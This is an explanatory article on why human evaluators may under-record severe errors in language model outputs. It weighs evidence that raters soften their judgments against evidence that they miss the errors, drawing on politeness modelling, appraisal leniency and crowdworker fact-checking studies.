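# Positivity bias in human ratings of language model outputs and its effect on reported error rates

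## How human ratings become a reported error rate

Researchers commonly measure how often a language model makes errors by asking human evaluators to judge a sample of its outputs. The evaluators read each output and fill in a form, and the completed forms are then summarized in a figure such as "3% of answers contained a severe error". A severe error is one in the form's worst category, which may be called "critical", "major" or "harmful". The reported severe-error rate is the share of outputs in which evaluators recorded a severe error, so it matches the true share only if their records are right.

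Positivity bias is a systematic tendency to record a more favourable judgment than the output warrants. When evaluators have this bias, published rates of severe error are too low. A low rate doesn't prove the bias, since the model may be good. If the rate is too low, there are three competing explanations: evaluators saw the severe errors but described them mildly, evaluators missed them, or the question and the scale produced the mild answers. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. For example, teaching evaluators to find errors doesn't help if they already found them but called them minor. Few experiments have tested the first explanation directly on ratings of language model outputs. Much of the evidence comes from survey research, staff appraisal and studies of politeness, and applies to model outputs only by analogy.

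### Why people still do the rating

Language models used as automated judges now do much of this rating. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. The share that used human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025, while the share that used automated judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46%.

Human ratings still matter because researchers check automated judges against them, although Yang and colleagues found such a comparison in only 16% of the 2025 papers. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts that automated ratings may replace human ones where the quality being rated is well defined and mistakes have minor consequences. Expert ratings remain the standard for safety assessment and mental health. If human evaluators call severe errors minor, an automated judge that does the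 same will look accurate.

### Four ways to record a judgment

For *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), Mei, Hsu and colleagues read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 to see how researchers collect human judgments of longer texts. Yes/no judgments were the most common, appearing in 26% of papers. Comparisons of two outputs and agreement scales each appeared in 22%, and numeric scales in 21%. A comparison can't yield an error rate, because the better of two answers can still be dangerous, but four other formats can.

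With a numbered scale, the evaluator scores the output, often from one to five. *Natural Language Generation* (2025), an overview of the field, calls this a common approach. With a Likert scale, the evaluator states how far they agree with a sentence such as "The answer is accurate". Researchers use such scales even for matters of fact. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that 9 used Likert scales to rate factual correctness and completeness. To get an error rate from a scale, someone has to decide which scores count as severe.

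With a yes/no flag, the evaluator answers a question such as "Does this answer contain harmful advice?", and the error rate is the share of answers marked "yes". There is no middle option, so an evaluator who thinks "harmful" is too strong a word can only choose "no".

In the third format, evaluators mark the exact words that are wrong and give each marked span an error type and a severity. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, sees the field moving toward this approach, with knowledgeable people annotating specific problems, because rating scales seem to work less well on the fluent text of current models.

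Finally, evaluators can write comments, which someone later sorts into categories and counts. Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, did this by hand for 297 faulty outputs. In one task, the model was supposed to rewrite offensive sentences politely. When an annotator commented that it had replied to the sentence instead, the comment went into the category "Reply instead of detoxification". If the categories include severity, the person sorting must infer it from the comment. If an evaluator writes "might want to double-check the dose" about a lethal dose, that person will probably rate the error as less severe than it is.

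### One output on its way to a published figure

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much painkiller to give a small child, and it clearly and confidently recommends ten times the safe dose. Three evaluators rate the answer on a five-point scale where 5 means no error, 3 a minor error and 1 a severe one.

Suppose three evaluators rate an otherwise helpful answer that recommends far too high a dose. The first reads quickly, misses the error and gives a 5. The second notices it but feels that a 1 would be harsh, and gives a 3. The third gives a 1. The average is 3, the score for a minor error. If the researchers take a vote on whether the error is severe, "severe" loses by two to one. Combining the scores can therefore hide a severe error that one evaluator recorded correctly. The error can also be lost when the paper reports an average score without a count of severe errors or an example of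 one.

Panels of this size are normal. Mei and colleagues found that three was both the median and the most common number of evaluators. Only about 30% of the papers explained how the researchers settled disagreements. Among those, the most common method was majority vote (38%), followed by averaging (24%) and discussion to reach consensus (17%). Readers of the other papers cannot tell what happened when only one evaluator gave a severe rating.

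Softening means noticing a severe error but recording it with a milder label or milder words, as the second evaluator did. The first evaluator did not soften anything, although the resulting record was even more favourable. Softening also differs from leniency, an evaluator's general tendency to rate the same work higher than others would. A lenient evaluator gives higher ratings to all answers, including good ones. An evaluator can be strict about grammar and still soften by avoiding the most severe label.

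A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by the wording of the question. The second evaluator might have answered "yes" to "Is this answer harmful?" but hesitated to answer "no" to "Is this answer safe?". Both questions are about the same fact but differ in polarity, meaning whether they name the bad quality or the good one.

### What an average can hide

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 outputs, 800 have no error, 150 have a minor error and 50 have a severe one. Evaluators notice every error but record 20 of the 50 severe ones (40%) as minor. They make no other mistakes.

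| | True state | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| No error (score 5) | 800 | 800 |
| Minor error (score 3) | 150 | 170 |
| Severe error (score 1) | 50 | 30 |
| Severe-error rate | 5% | 3% |
| Mean score | 4.50 | 4.54 |

The ratings now omit 20 of the 50 severe errors, but the mean has risen by only 0.04 points, to 4.54. It would have risen by the same amount if the developers had fixed 20 minor errors and left all 50 severe ones, so a reader who sees only the mean cannot tell whether the model improved slightly or the raters were more lenient. In smaller studies, the shift is too small to distinguish from chance. The median sample in the papers that Mei and colleagues read was 170 outputs. With scores spread as they are here, the standard error of the mean for a sample of that size is about 0.08, twice the shift.

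For many uses, rare severe errors matter most. Reiter describes a medical system whose output is good 99.9% of the time and harmful 0.1% of the time, which he considers unacceptable. Such a system would look almost perfect if judged by its mean score.

Two measures describe the evaluators' accuracy better than the mean does. Sensitivity is the share of outputs with a severe error that evaluators record as having one, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Specificity is the share of outputs without a severe error that they record as free of one, here 950 of 950, or 100%. Sensitivity would still be 60% and the reported rate 3% if the evaluators had missed the other 20 severe errors instead of rating them too leniently, so the reported rate alone doesn't show which happened.

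An accurate reported rate also does not prove that the evaluators did well. If specificity were 98%, evaluators would wrongly flag 19 of the 950 outputs without a severe error, and the reported rate would rise to 4.9%. That is close to the true rate of 5%, but 19 of the 49 flagged outputs would have no severe error. Researchers who know both sensitivity and specificity can correct the reported rate with a formula.

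A large news study shows how much a reported error rate can depend on severity labels. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 project of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, professional journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers from AI assistants to questions about the news. They found at least one "significant issue" in 45% of answers, the study's headline figure. The BBC/EBU toolkit for the study explains a significant issue as something that could materially mislead the user. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* also reports that 81% of answers had a problem of some kind. In 36% of answers, then, the journalists found a fault but judged it less than significant. If they had rated one in ten of the answers with significant issues as less serious than they were, the true headline figure would have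 been 50% and the 81% would not have changed, but the two percentages cannot show whether this happened.

### Errors that authors leave out

Authors can underreport errors just as evaluators can, even when every evaluator has been careful. The two problems need different evidence, because counting what papers omit doesn't show what evaluators wrote on their forms.

The best-known measurement of authors' underreporting is *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues, 2021). The researchers had planned to classify the errors that text-generation systems make, using papers from the field's own conferences, but the papers contained too little information about errors, so they measured the underreporting instead. They selected the papers from conferences in 2010, 2015 and 2020 that presented a system producing text, and recorded whether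 each paper mentioned any error in the output and whether it included an error analysis, meaning a systematic search for errors with a count of each type. A second person checked every decision.

| Conference year | Suitable papers | Mention any error | Include an error analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| 2015 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 2020 | 35 | 19 | 4 |

Over the three years, 42 of the 71 papers mentioned no errors. A larger share of the 2020 papers mentioned them, although van Miltenburg and colleagues judged most of the mentions general or superficial. The sample is small and comes from one specialist community, and the papers describe systems older than today's chatbots.

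*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) later examined 66 papers from a wider set of conferences and found that 15, or 23%, contained an error analysis or showed some failures of the model. This does not show that the rate doubled from the 11% for 2020, because the criterion was looser and a paper counted even if it gave only a few examples of failure.

In a follow-up survey with 72 responses, *Barriers and enabling factors for error analysis in NLG research*, van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues asked researchers what would make them more likely to do an error analysis. The top answers were more time, more money and more attention from reviewers. Almost all respondents thought error analyses were valuable. These answers suggest that researchers leave errors out more because of poor incentives than to conceal them, though few people would admit in a survey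 to hiding their system's failures. The practice has been slow to change, and in 2025 Chirkova and colleagues still described manual error analysis as often skipped.

From late 2022, major conferences in the field required every paper to have a section on its limitations. In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) used a language model, with human oversight, to sort the contents of 16,067 such sections. Fewer than 10% of papers had one before the rule, and by the end of 2025 all of them did. Statements about the study's scope, such as which languages or model sizes it left out, appeared in 63% of the sections. Only about 7% contained a statement that the method fell short of rivals or gave meagre gains, and about 2% mentioned invented or incoherent output. Some of this gap is innocent, because authors seldom publish a method that loses to its rivals and may discuss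 errors elsewhere in the paper.

Thaeprasit and colleagues found that 23% of admissions of underperformance came directly after a statement of strong results, compared with 9% when the same statements were randomly ordered. They call this a "preemptive buffer". After admitting a limitation of any kind, authors also turned to future work more often than chance would predict. This looks much like authors softening their admissions, but Thaeprasit and colleagues had only the order of the statements and could not confirm what the authors intended.

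## The view that evaluators see serious errors and describe them mildly

People often describe bad work in milder words than they would use in private. Someone who hated a friend's poem may say that it "wasn't bad". Evaluators who describe severe errors in language model outputs mildly may be doing the same thing. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) explains this behavior between people with a mathematical model of a speaker who has to comment on another person's work and wants to be informative, to be kind, and to come across as both.

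### The model of polite speech

In their main example, Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann how good it was. Ann's true opinion, s, is a score from zero to three hearts. Her comment, w, can be "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing", or any of these with "not" in front. Bob has no idea how good the poem was, but he knows that Ann may be trying to be nice. The model gives each possible comment a total utility:

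U(w; s) = ω_inf · U_inf(w; s) + ω_soc · U_soc(w) + ω_pres · U_pres(w; φ) − C(w)

The three weights ω express how much Ann cares about each goal. The other terms are:

- U_inf(w; s) = ln P(s | w), the informational utility. P(s | w) is the probability that Bob assigns to Ann's true score after hearing her comment. The logarithm is zero if Bob is certain of the truth and falls steeply as the truth looks less likely to him.
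- U_soc(w), the social utility, is the number of hearts that Bob expects the poem to have earned after hearing the comment. It doesn't depend on Ann's true opinion, so flattery scores best.
- U_pres(w; φ) = ln P(φ | w), the presentational utility. Here φ is the mix of motives that Ann wants Bob to see in her, from 0 (only kind) to 1 (only informative), and P(φ | w) is how strongly Bob believes in that mix after hearing her.
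- C(w) is the effort of saying the comment. Comments with "not" are longer and cost more.

Ann usually chooses the comment with the highest utility. Her probability of choosing a comment is proportional to exp(α · U), so a larger α makes her more consistent.

Suppose the poem deserved zero hearts. The table below uses the weights that Yoon and colleagues estimated for speakers who wanted to be both informative and kind: 0.36 for informing, 0.11 for kindness and 0.54 for self-presentation. Bob's beliefs and the costs are invented for illustration.

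| Comment | Bob's probability of zero hearts | Hearts Bob expects | Bob's probability that Ann is both honest and kind | Cost | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible" | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | −1.27 |
| "not good" | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.1 | −0.82 |
| "amazing" | 0.02 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 0 | −2.14 |

For "terrible", the sum is 0.36 × ln 0.90 + 0.11 × 0.1 + 0.54 × ln 0.10, or −0.038 + 0.011 − 1.243 = −1.270. For "not good", it is −0.287 + 0.066 − 0.495 − 0.100 = −0.816. With α = 3, Ann is about four times as likely to say "not good" as "terrible". Without the third term in each sum, which represents self-presentation, "terrible" would score higher (−0.03 against −0.32), because the small gain in kindness from "not good" doesn't make up for the lost information. Saying "not good" makes Ann look decent but lowers Bob's confidence that the poem earned the lowest score from 90% to 45%.

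### What people chose to say

To test the model, Yoon and colleagues recruited 202 people in the United States through an online work platform. Each read 12 scenarios like Ann and Bob's, which gave the speaker's true opinion as a rating in hearts and said whether she wanted to be informative, kind or both. The participants then chose what she would most likely say. Because they had seen the rating, any who chose mild wording did so knowing how bad the performance was.

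Participants chose more comments with "not" for bad performances when the speaker had both goals than when she had only one. For performances worth zero hearts, they favoured "not terrible" and "not bad", which are milder than the "not good" of the worked case and false if taken literally. The full model accounted for 97% of the variation in their choices and was the only version that reproduced the strong preference for "not terrible" and "not bad". It explained the data at least 50,000 times better than the next best version, which left out kindness.

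Kindness had an estimated weight of only 0.11 even among speakers who were trying to be both kind and informative, while self-presentation had a weight of 0.54. An evaluator may not care about a chatbot's feelings (whether people are polite to computers is a separate question) but may still want to seem fair and reasonable to the researchers who will read the form. Applying the model to evaluators goes beyond anything its authors tested. Yoon and colleagues also point out that a speaker who wants to look informative should speak more negatively than one who simply is informative, so an evaluator who wants to look rigorous might instead exaggerate errors.

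Participants used far fewer negations to describe bad performances when the speaker's only goal was to give accurate feedback. Most rating forms ask for accuracy, so their evaluators are closer to that condition than to the one with mixed goals. The experiment therefore provides the strongest evidence of softening for cases where evaluators have reason to think they should be tactful.

Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave the same scenarios to 11 language models, most of them released in 2024. GPT-4o's choices matched the human participants' most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.11 for the smallest model. When asked to be both informative and kind about a performance worth zero hearts, the best-fitting open model preferred "wasn't terrible", as people did. When the only goal was to inform, people often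 chose "was bad", but the models sometimes still chose softer wording.

In a second experiment, 156 people and three of the models wrote their own replies. Of the 1,248 replies, 527 described the performance with an adjective, as in the original task, and only 35 of those (6.6%) softened it with "not". People who can write freely can also be gentle by hedging, or by praising one part and leaving out the rest. A researcher who searched evaluators' comments for phrases like "not great" would miss most of the softening.

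### Positive words in negative reviews

Online reviews show how people criticize when nobody has told them which goal to pursue. Aithal and Tan (2021), in *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*, analysed ten sets of English reviews of restaurants, hotels, films, consumer products and scientific papers. They classed reviews that gave fewer than three points out of five as negative, then used dictionaries to count positive and negative words.

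In all ten sets, the negative reviews contained more positive words than negative ones, although in one set of short film reviews the difference was not statistically significant. This is partly because reviewers negate positive words, as in "not clean" or "not convincing". In negative reviews, they put a negation directly before a positive word more often than before a negative one, and about 20 times as often in reviews of scientific papers.

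Such phrases explain only a small part of the pattern, however, because on average 11.3% of the positive words in negative reviews came directly after a negation. Aithal and Tan therefore used a language model trained on reviews to classify whole sentences. The model classified about 65% of the sentences with positive words as negative, which suggests that reviewers often negate praise less directly, for example by writing that a restaurant "failed to impress". The rest may be actual praise, such as a compliment about the breakfast at a bad hotel. Aithal and Tan also didn't measure how strong the criticism was, so their counts can't show that a reviewer who wrote "not great" privately thought "awful".

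These reviewers used mild words but still gave low scores, which suggests that an error rate based on comments is more likely to be too low than one based on scores. The evidence is lopsided, though, because a reviewer who hated a restaurant but softened the score to three stars would not appear among the negative reviews.

### What a later reader can recover

Readers can sometimes tell how severe a softened comment was meant to be, in which case the softening does little harm. *A hotel that is not bad isn't good* (Kamoen, Mos and Dekker, 2015) varied the wording of hotel reviews and had participants rate the hotel, the text and the reviewer. Positive reviews earned lower ratings with wordings like "not bad" than with wordings like "good", but negative reviews earned similar ratings whether they used "not good" or "bad". A second study found the same pattern for restaurants. In two more,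 changing what participants expected of the hotel beforehand did not alter the effect of the wording. The researchers concluded that readers take "not good" as a polite way of saying "bad".

Listeners often hear more criticism in a negated adjective than it literally expresses, which linguists call negative strengthening. Jeong, Potts and Degen tested why this effect is stronger for positive adjectives such as "good" than for negative ones. Their results suggest that both the adjective's polarity and the listener's awareness that the speaker may want to spare someone's feelings contribute.

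This weakens the case for a serious loss of meaning, at least for "not good", but doesn't eliminate it, because Kamoen and colleagues compared "not good" with "bad", not with "terrible". If an evaluator calls a lethal dosing error "not good", a reader who takes that to mean "bad" still has to guess whether the error belongs in the worst category. Readers have even more to guess with "not terrible" and "not bad", the phrases that people preferred in the politeness experiment.

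Politeness researchers call a criticism "off-record" when the speaker only hints at it. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an automated judge could identify the type of politeness in 135 remarks from Zhao and Hawkins's collection. The judge recognized all 31 blunt remarks but only 1 of the 14 off-record ones. The paper attributes this to the original annotators having known the speaker's private score, which the judge did not. "It was interesting" is clearly an understatement if the speaker privately gave zero hearts out of three, but without the score it could be mild praise.

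The test used only 14 such remarks, and the judge was a language model instead of a human coder. It had to name a type of politeness, not the severity of a fault. But a person who sorts evaluators' comments into categories, as Chirkova and colleagues did, also doesn't know what the evaluator privately thought. If the form doesn't ask for a severity label alongside the comment, the coder may be unable to tell how serious the evaluator thought the error was.

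A polite statement can still report a severe error, as in "I'm sorry to say this dose could kill a child". In another part of the study, Li and colleagues took 13 remarks by language models playing Werewolf, a game in which players try to expose hidden enemies. A language model rewrote each remark in several styles, and two researchers judged whether the meaning had survived. Both thought it had in 12 of the 13 rewrites that used hedges or other deferential wording, but in only 1 of the 13 that used hints. One hint replaced an accusation with "I'll leave it to everyone else to decide what that pattern usually means". The two researchers often disagreed, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is wide.

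Coders can also misjudge comments when they use words differently from the evaluator. Tenenbaum and Hawkins studied how speakers of British and American English interpret words such as "quite" and "very". Their experiments support an explanation based on both differences in what the words mean and norms such as politeness. If an evaluator in one country writes "quite serious", a coder in the other may assign the error the wrong severity.

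### Leniency in staff appraisal

Most rating forms ask for a number or a label, not a sentence. Firms have used such forms for decades to appraise their staff. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, compiled published ratings from firms with five-point scales. Supervisors very rarely used the two lowest categories. They most often chose the middle category or the one above it, and they placed many more employees in the upper categories than in the lower ones.

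Supervisors have reasons to avoid giving low ratings, which can prevent an employee from getting a pay rise and damage the supervisor's relationship with them. If these reasons affect ratings, ratings should be higher when they determine pay or promotion than when only researchers will see them. Jawahar and Williams (1998), in *Where all the Children are Above Average*, tested this with a meta-analysis that combined 22 studies with a total of 57,775 people. Each study compared ratings for administrative purposes such as pay with ratings for research or staff development.

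Administrative ratings averaged 0.25 standard deviations higher, or 0.32 after correcting for the unreliability of performance ratings. Even a small shift can have a large effect at the bottom of a scale. If ratings follow a bell curve and 5% of them fall in the worst category, raising every rating by 0.25 standard deviations leaves only about 2.9% there.

The effect varied widely between studies. Jawahar and Williams estimated that the true effect could range from −0.46 to 1.11 depending on the circumstances, so administrative ratings may be harsher in some settings. Three studies supplied 92% of the people, so the main analysis gave every study equal weight to keep those three from dominating. Weighting by size would have raised the uncorrected average from 0.25 to 0.40.

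The circumstances that made the effect larger or smaller are important for language model evaluation. The table gives the corrected effects in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Larger effect | Smaller effect | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Workplace: 0.41 | Laboratory: 0.09 | Yes |
| Raters | People in organizations: 0.50 | Students: 0.22 | Yes |
| Direction | Rating subordinates: 0.40 | Rating superiors: 0.09 | Yes |
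| What raters judged | People observed live: 0.41 | People on video: −0.04 | Yes |
| What raters judged | People observed live: 0.41 | Written descriptions: 0.15 | No |
| Rating scale | Simple graphic scale: 0.34 | Scale with described behaviours: 0.03 | No |

Some of these groups are tiny, with only two studies using video and only two using scales with described behaviours. Still, the effect was largest when real managers rated real subordinates whom they had watched at work. An evaluator who reads anonymous chatbot answers has no such relationship. Their situation is closer to the laboratory studies and the studies that used written descriptions, where the effect was small. Research on staff appraisal is therefore weak evidence that a crowdworker will describe a severe error mildly. It is more relevant to a developer's employees who rate a colleague's model before a release, because a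 harsh rating could hurt someone they know.

McNeal (2019) reviews other causes of leniency in *The Effects of Rater Performance and Perspective on Rating Leniency*. In one study, raters were more lenient when they knew they would have to give the feedback face to face. In another, raters who believed their ratings would influence important decisions were less lenient than those who thought the appraisal was unimportant. This second finding is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis, unless believing that a rating matters also makes people rate more carefully. In samples of police officers and nurses, differences in leniency between raters accounted for over a quarter of the variation in ratings, so a panel that happens to contain strict evaluators may have no overall bias toward mildness.

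### Perhaps the work is simply good

Raters who rarely use the bottom of a scale aren't necessarily lenient. Firms try to hire capable people, train them and dismiss those who do badly, so most of the remaining staff may deserve good ratings. McNeal makes this objection to two common ways of measuring leniency. One compares the average rating with the midpoint of the scale, which assumes that the average employee in every firm is mediocre. The other looks for a lopsided distribution of ratings, which assumes that true performance is symmetrically distributed. The objection is at least as strong for language models, because developers test and retrain a model before they release it, so severe errors may really be rare.

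McNeal's preferred test is to compare ratings with true performance. This is seldom possible in an office, but *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Kusterer and Sliwka, 2023) used a task that made it possible. Online workers typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, so each worker's true performance was the percentage they got right. Other participants, acting as supervisors, saw part of the work and rated each worker by estimating their overall percentage. Some supervisors' ratings also determined the worker's bonus, at two extra cents per percentage point.

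Supervisors gave higher ratings when the ratings determined a bonus. Rilke and Sliwka later analysed the 260 ratings from supervisors who had seen one page of ten and had no reward for accuracy. For the same number of correct answers on that page, ratings were 9.7 points higher on the 100-point scale when they determined a bonus. Better work can't explain this difference, since the observed work was held constant, and missed errors can't easily explain it, since both groups saw the number of correct answers.

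People do sometimes record a better judgment than the evidence supports, even for strangers they will never meet. But the supervisors in Kusterer and Sliwka's study were lenient rather than softening in the narrow sense, since they raised their ratings by a similar amount for good and bad workers and showed no special reluctance to use the bottom of the scale. Their motive is less clear. Kusterer and Sliwka measured each supervisor's generosity by asking them to divide money between themselves and a worker. They expected the generous supervisors to be the most lenient when a bonus was at stake, but found no such pattern. Generous supervisors spent longer on the task and rated more accurately. Paying supervisors for accuracy reduced leniency, which suggests that at least some of it was under their control.

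*Social Ties and Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Breuer, Nieken and Sliwka, 2010) found similar evidence in a real workplace, a call centre that recorded both supervisors' ratings and more objective measures of performance. Among employees with the same measured performance, those in smaller teams received better ratings. There was also some evidence that supervisors favoured employees they had rated before. Closer ties are the likely reason, although a supervisor in a small team may also notice good work that the measures leave out.

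## The view that evaluators miss the errors

On this view, evaluators report few severe errors because they read well-written answers and find nothing wrong with them, not out of tact or fear of seeming harsh. Evaluators can be deliberately lenient only if they know how good an answer is, and often they don't. Someone who has never given painkillers to a child can't tell a safe dose from one ten times too high just by reading the sentence that recommends it. If they don't look up the dose, they may sincerely record the answer as correct.

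The case is strongest for crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. They lack most of the reasons managers have to be lenient, but they have a reason to hurry.

### Why a false answer can look right

People often judge how much an author knows by how fluent, confident and detailed the writing is. This is a reasonable shortcut with human authors, who tend to write vaguely about subjects they don't understand. It works badly with language models, which can write as smoothly about an event that never happened as about a real one. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Steyvers and colleagues in which people trusted an answer more when it included phrases such as "I am sure". They also trusted longer answers more, even when those answers were less accurate.

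The alternative is to check the facts, which takes time. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google and paid them £0.60 per pair of answers. Median pay came to more than £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes per pair. In that time a worker had to read the prompt and both answers, look for up to ten types of error in each and score their overall quality. The fee was fixed, so checking for longer lowered a worker's hourly pay.

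Evaluators may also rely on citations without checking them. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who put their own questions to two anonymous chatbots with web search and chose the better answer. Longer answers and answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims. The estimated association with winning was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, where zero means no association. This suggests that many voters noticed the citations without opening them. These are correlations, though, and the answers with irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways.

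People don't always reward citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that human judges preferred answers with fewer citations in total, and penalized those whose inline citations didn't match the reference list. A reader can spot such a mismatch on the page, but has to open and read a cited article to find out that it doesn't support a claim.

### Tone and the reported rate of factual errors

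Hosking and colleagues tested whether tone affects error ratings. They had five language models, including Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. For some outputs, they gave the model a hidden instruction to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. They also used instructions to write in simple or complex language.

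One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the 1,500 outputs from one to five. A second group marked whether each output contained various types of error. A third rated how assertive and complex the outputs were, which confirmed that the instructions had worked. The three researchers checked 300 outputs themselves, since a change of style might also change how many errors a model makes. The table excludes refusals.

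| Style | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers | First rate as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The error rate reported by the crowdworkers fell by more than two thirds from the cautious style to the authoritative style, while the rate reported by the researchers roughly doubled. Someone relying on the crowdworkers would have picked the authoritative style as the most accurate, when it was one of the least. Complexity had little effect on the rate the crowdworkers reported.

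The researchers' figures are uncertain. They spread 300 outputs over five styles, so each figure is based on about 60 outputs at most, and the apparent doubling could be chance. They were also testing their own hypothesis. Some of the gap between the two columns probably comes from how they combined ratings. In an earlier experiment with a similar set-up, four crowdworkers judged each output and the majority answer counted, with a tie counting as half an error. If each worker independently caught 30% of the outputs with errors, this rule would count only about 22% of them.

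Softening could explain why the crowdworkers reported fewer errors than the researchers in every style, but it doesn't easily explain the effect of tone. A tactful evaluator should, if anything, be gentler with a hesitant answer than with a boastful one, yet the crowdworkers reported the most errors in the cautious answers. Deference is a stronger alternative to the view that they missed the errors. An evaluator who suspects that a confident answer is wrong may want more evidence before contradicting it. The confident tone would then have raised the crowdworkers' response threshold, the amount of evidence they need before reporting an error. Yes/no answers can't distinguish this from failing to notice the error, although a second look at the same output might.

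The earlier experiment suggests that simple inattention does not explain the missed errors. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different prompt, and the crowdworkers rated these below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time. They also agreed closely on whether an answer was a refusal (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but less on whether it contained a factual error (0.64). An evaluator can detect a refusal or an answer to the wrong question just by reading, but often has to look something up to detect a factual error.

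### When a wrong answer beats a short one

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted errors in answers, so they knew where the errors were. They used GPT-4 to write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then edited the answers by hand. The versions differed in length, language mistakes and factual errors. Minor factual errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers. Major ones were false facts and bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress.

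Evaluators saw two answers side by side and chose the better one or declared a tie. Together, 377 crowdworkers judged all 5,280 comparisons, and 20 experts, each with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system used to rank chess players. Each version started at 1,000 points and gained or lost points with each comparison.

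| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers' rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,091 | 1,162 |
| One minor factual error | 1,074 | 1,137 |
| About three minor factual errors | 1,032 | 1,024 |
| About three major factual errors | 1,025 | 892 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1,041 | 1,138 |
| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | 1,015 | 1,108 |
| Correct, but half as long | 970 | 1,029 |

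The crowdworkers' ratings imply that an answer with three major errors would beat a short, correct one about 58% of the time, counting ties as half a win. The experts' ratings put that figure at about 31%. Crowdworkers also rated the answers with major errors slightly above those with grammatical mistakes. They rated answers with three minor errors and answers with three major ones only 7 points apart, compared with 132 for the experts. This gap matters most for severe-error rates, because evaluators have to distinguish major errors from minor ones to count them.

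Softening doesn't predict this ranking. Evaluators who are reluctant to criticize might declare more ties, but being equally gentle with both answers wouldn't lead them to rank a wrong answer above a right one.

Alternatively, the crowdworkers may have noticed the errors but cared more about length. Wu and Aji therefore asked evaluators to judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. For accuracy, the crowdworkers gave short answers with major errors 955 points, almost the same as the 963 they gave short correct answers. The experts gave them 787 and 1,040, respectively.

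The experiment's results may reflect careless reading more than persuasive writing. People can doubt that ten cups of coffee will reduce stress without looking it up, so some crowdworkers probably skimmed the answers, even though the form made them wait 20 seconds before submitting.

### Newer models and better evaluators

Both experiments date from 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated the assertiveness experiment with current models. However, *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that an assertive tone can also sway automated judges. Recent studies show that well-qualified and well-motivated human evaluators still miss errors.

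For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in long research reports by AI agents. The specialists proposed questions from fields in which they had published and chose the reports they felt most confident about. They knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests, which consisted of 143 claims whose truth the researchers knew, including 120 with planted errors. The specialists reported high confidence but judged only 60.8% of these claims correctly. At least 33 of their 56 mistakes were planted errors they missed, because only 23 of the claims were true.

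The specialists then saw AI agents' verdicts and evidence and could revise their own judgments. After three rounds with increasingly capable agents, their accuracy reached 90.9%. In the first round, they corrected their own mistakes on 22.4% of the claims, while the agents' wrong verdicts misled them on only 2.8%. This improvement is consistent with the view that they had missed the errors. Specialists who had recognized an error but softened their verdict would not have needed the evidence, though an agent's blunt verdict might have encouraged them to be blunter.

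In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) asked crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test to mark errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that language models had written from data. Other language models marked errors in the same texts. The researchers checked a sample of the models' marks and found about half of them correct. The crowdworkers had marked only 51% of the text covered by these correct marks, or 24% if the type of error also had to match. Some of this gap may reflect disagreement about where an error begins and ends.

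The researchers also checked 108 of the crowdworkers' own marks:

| Verdict on the crowdworkers' mark | Number |
|---|---|
| Correct | 49 |
| Partially correct | 4 |
| Wrong category | 17 |
| Incorrect | 31 |
| Undecidable | 7 |

Softening can't explain the 31 incorrect marks, because those workers were too critical. It might explain some of the 17 marks in the wrong category, if workers chose a category that sounded milder, though the categories described types of error, such as "contradictory" and "misleading", not degrees of severity.

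### Poor checking can also raise the rate

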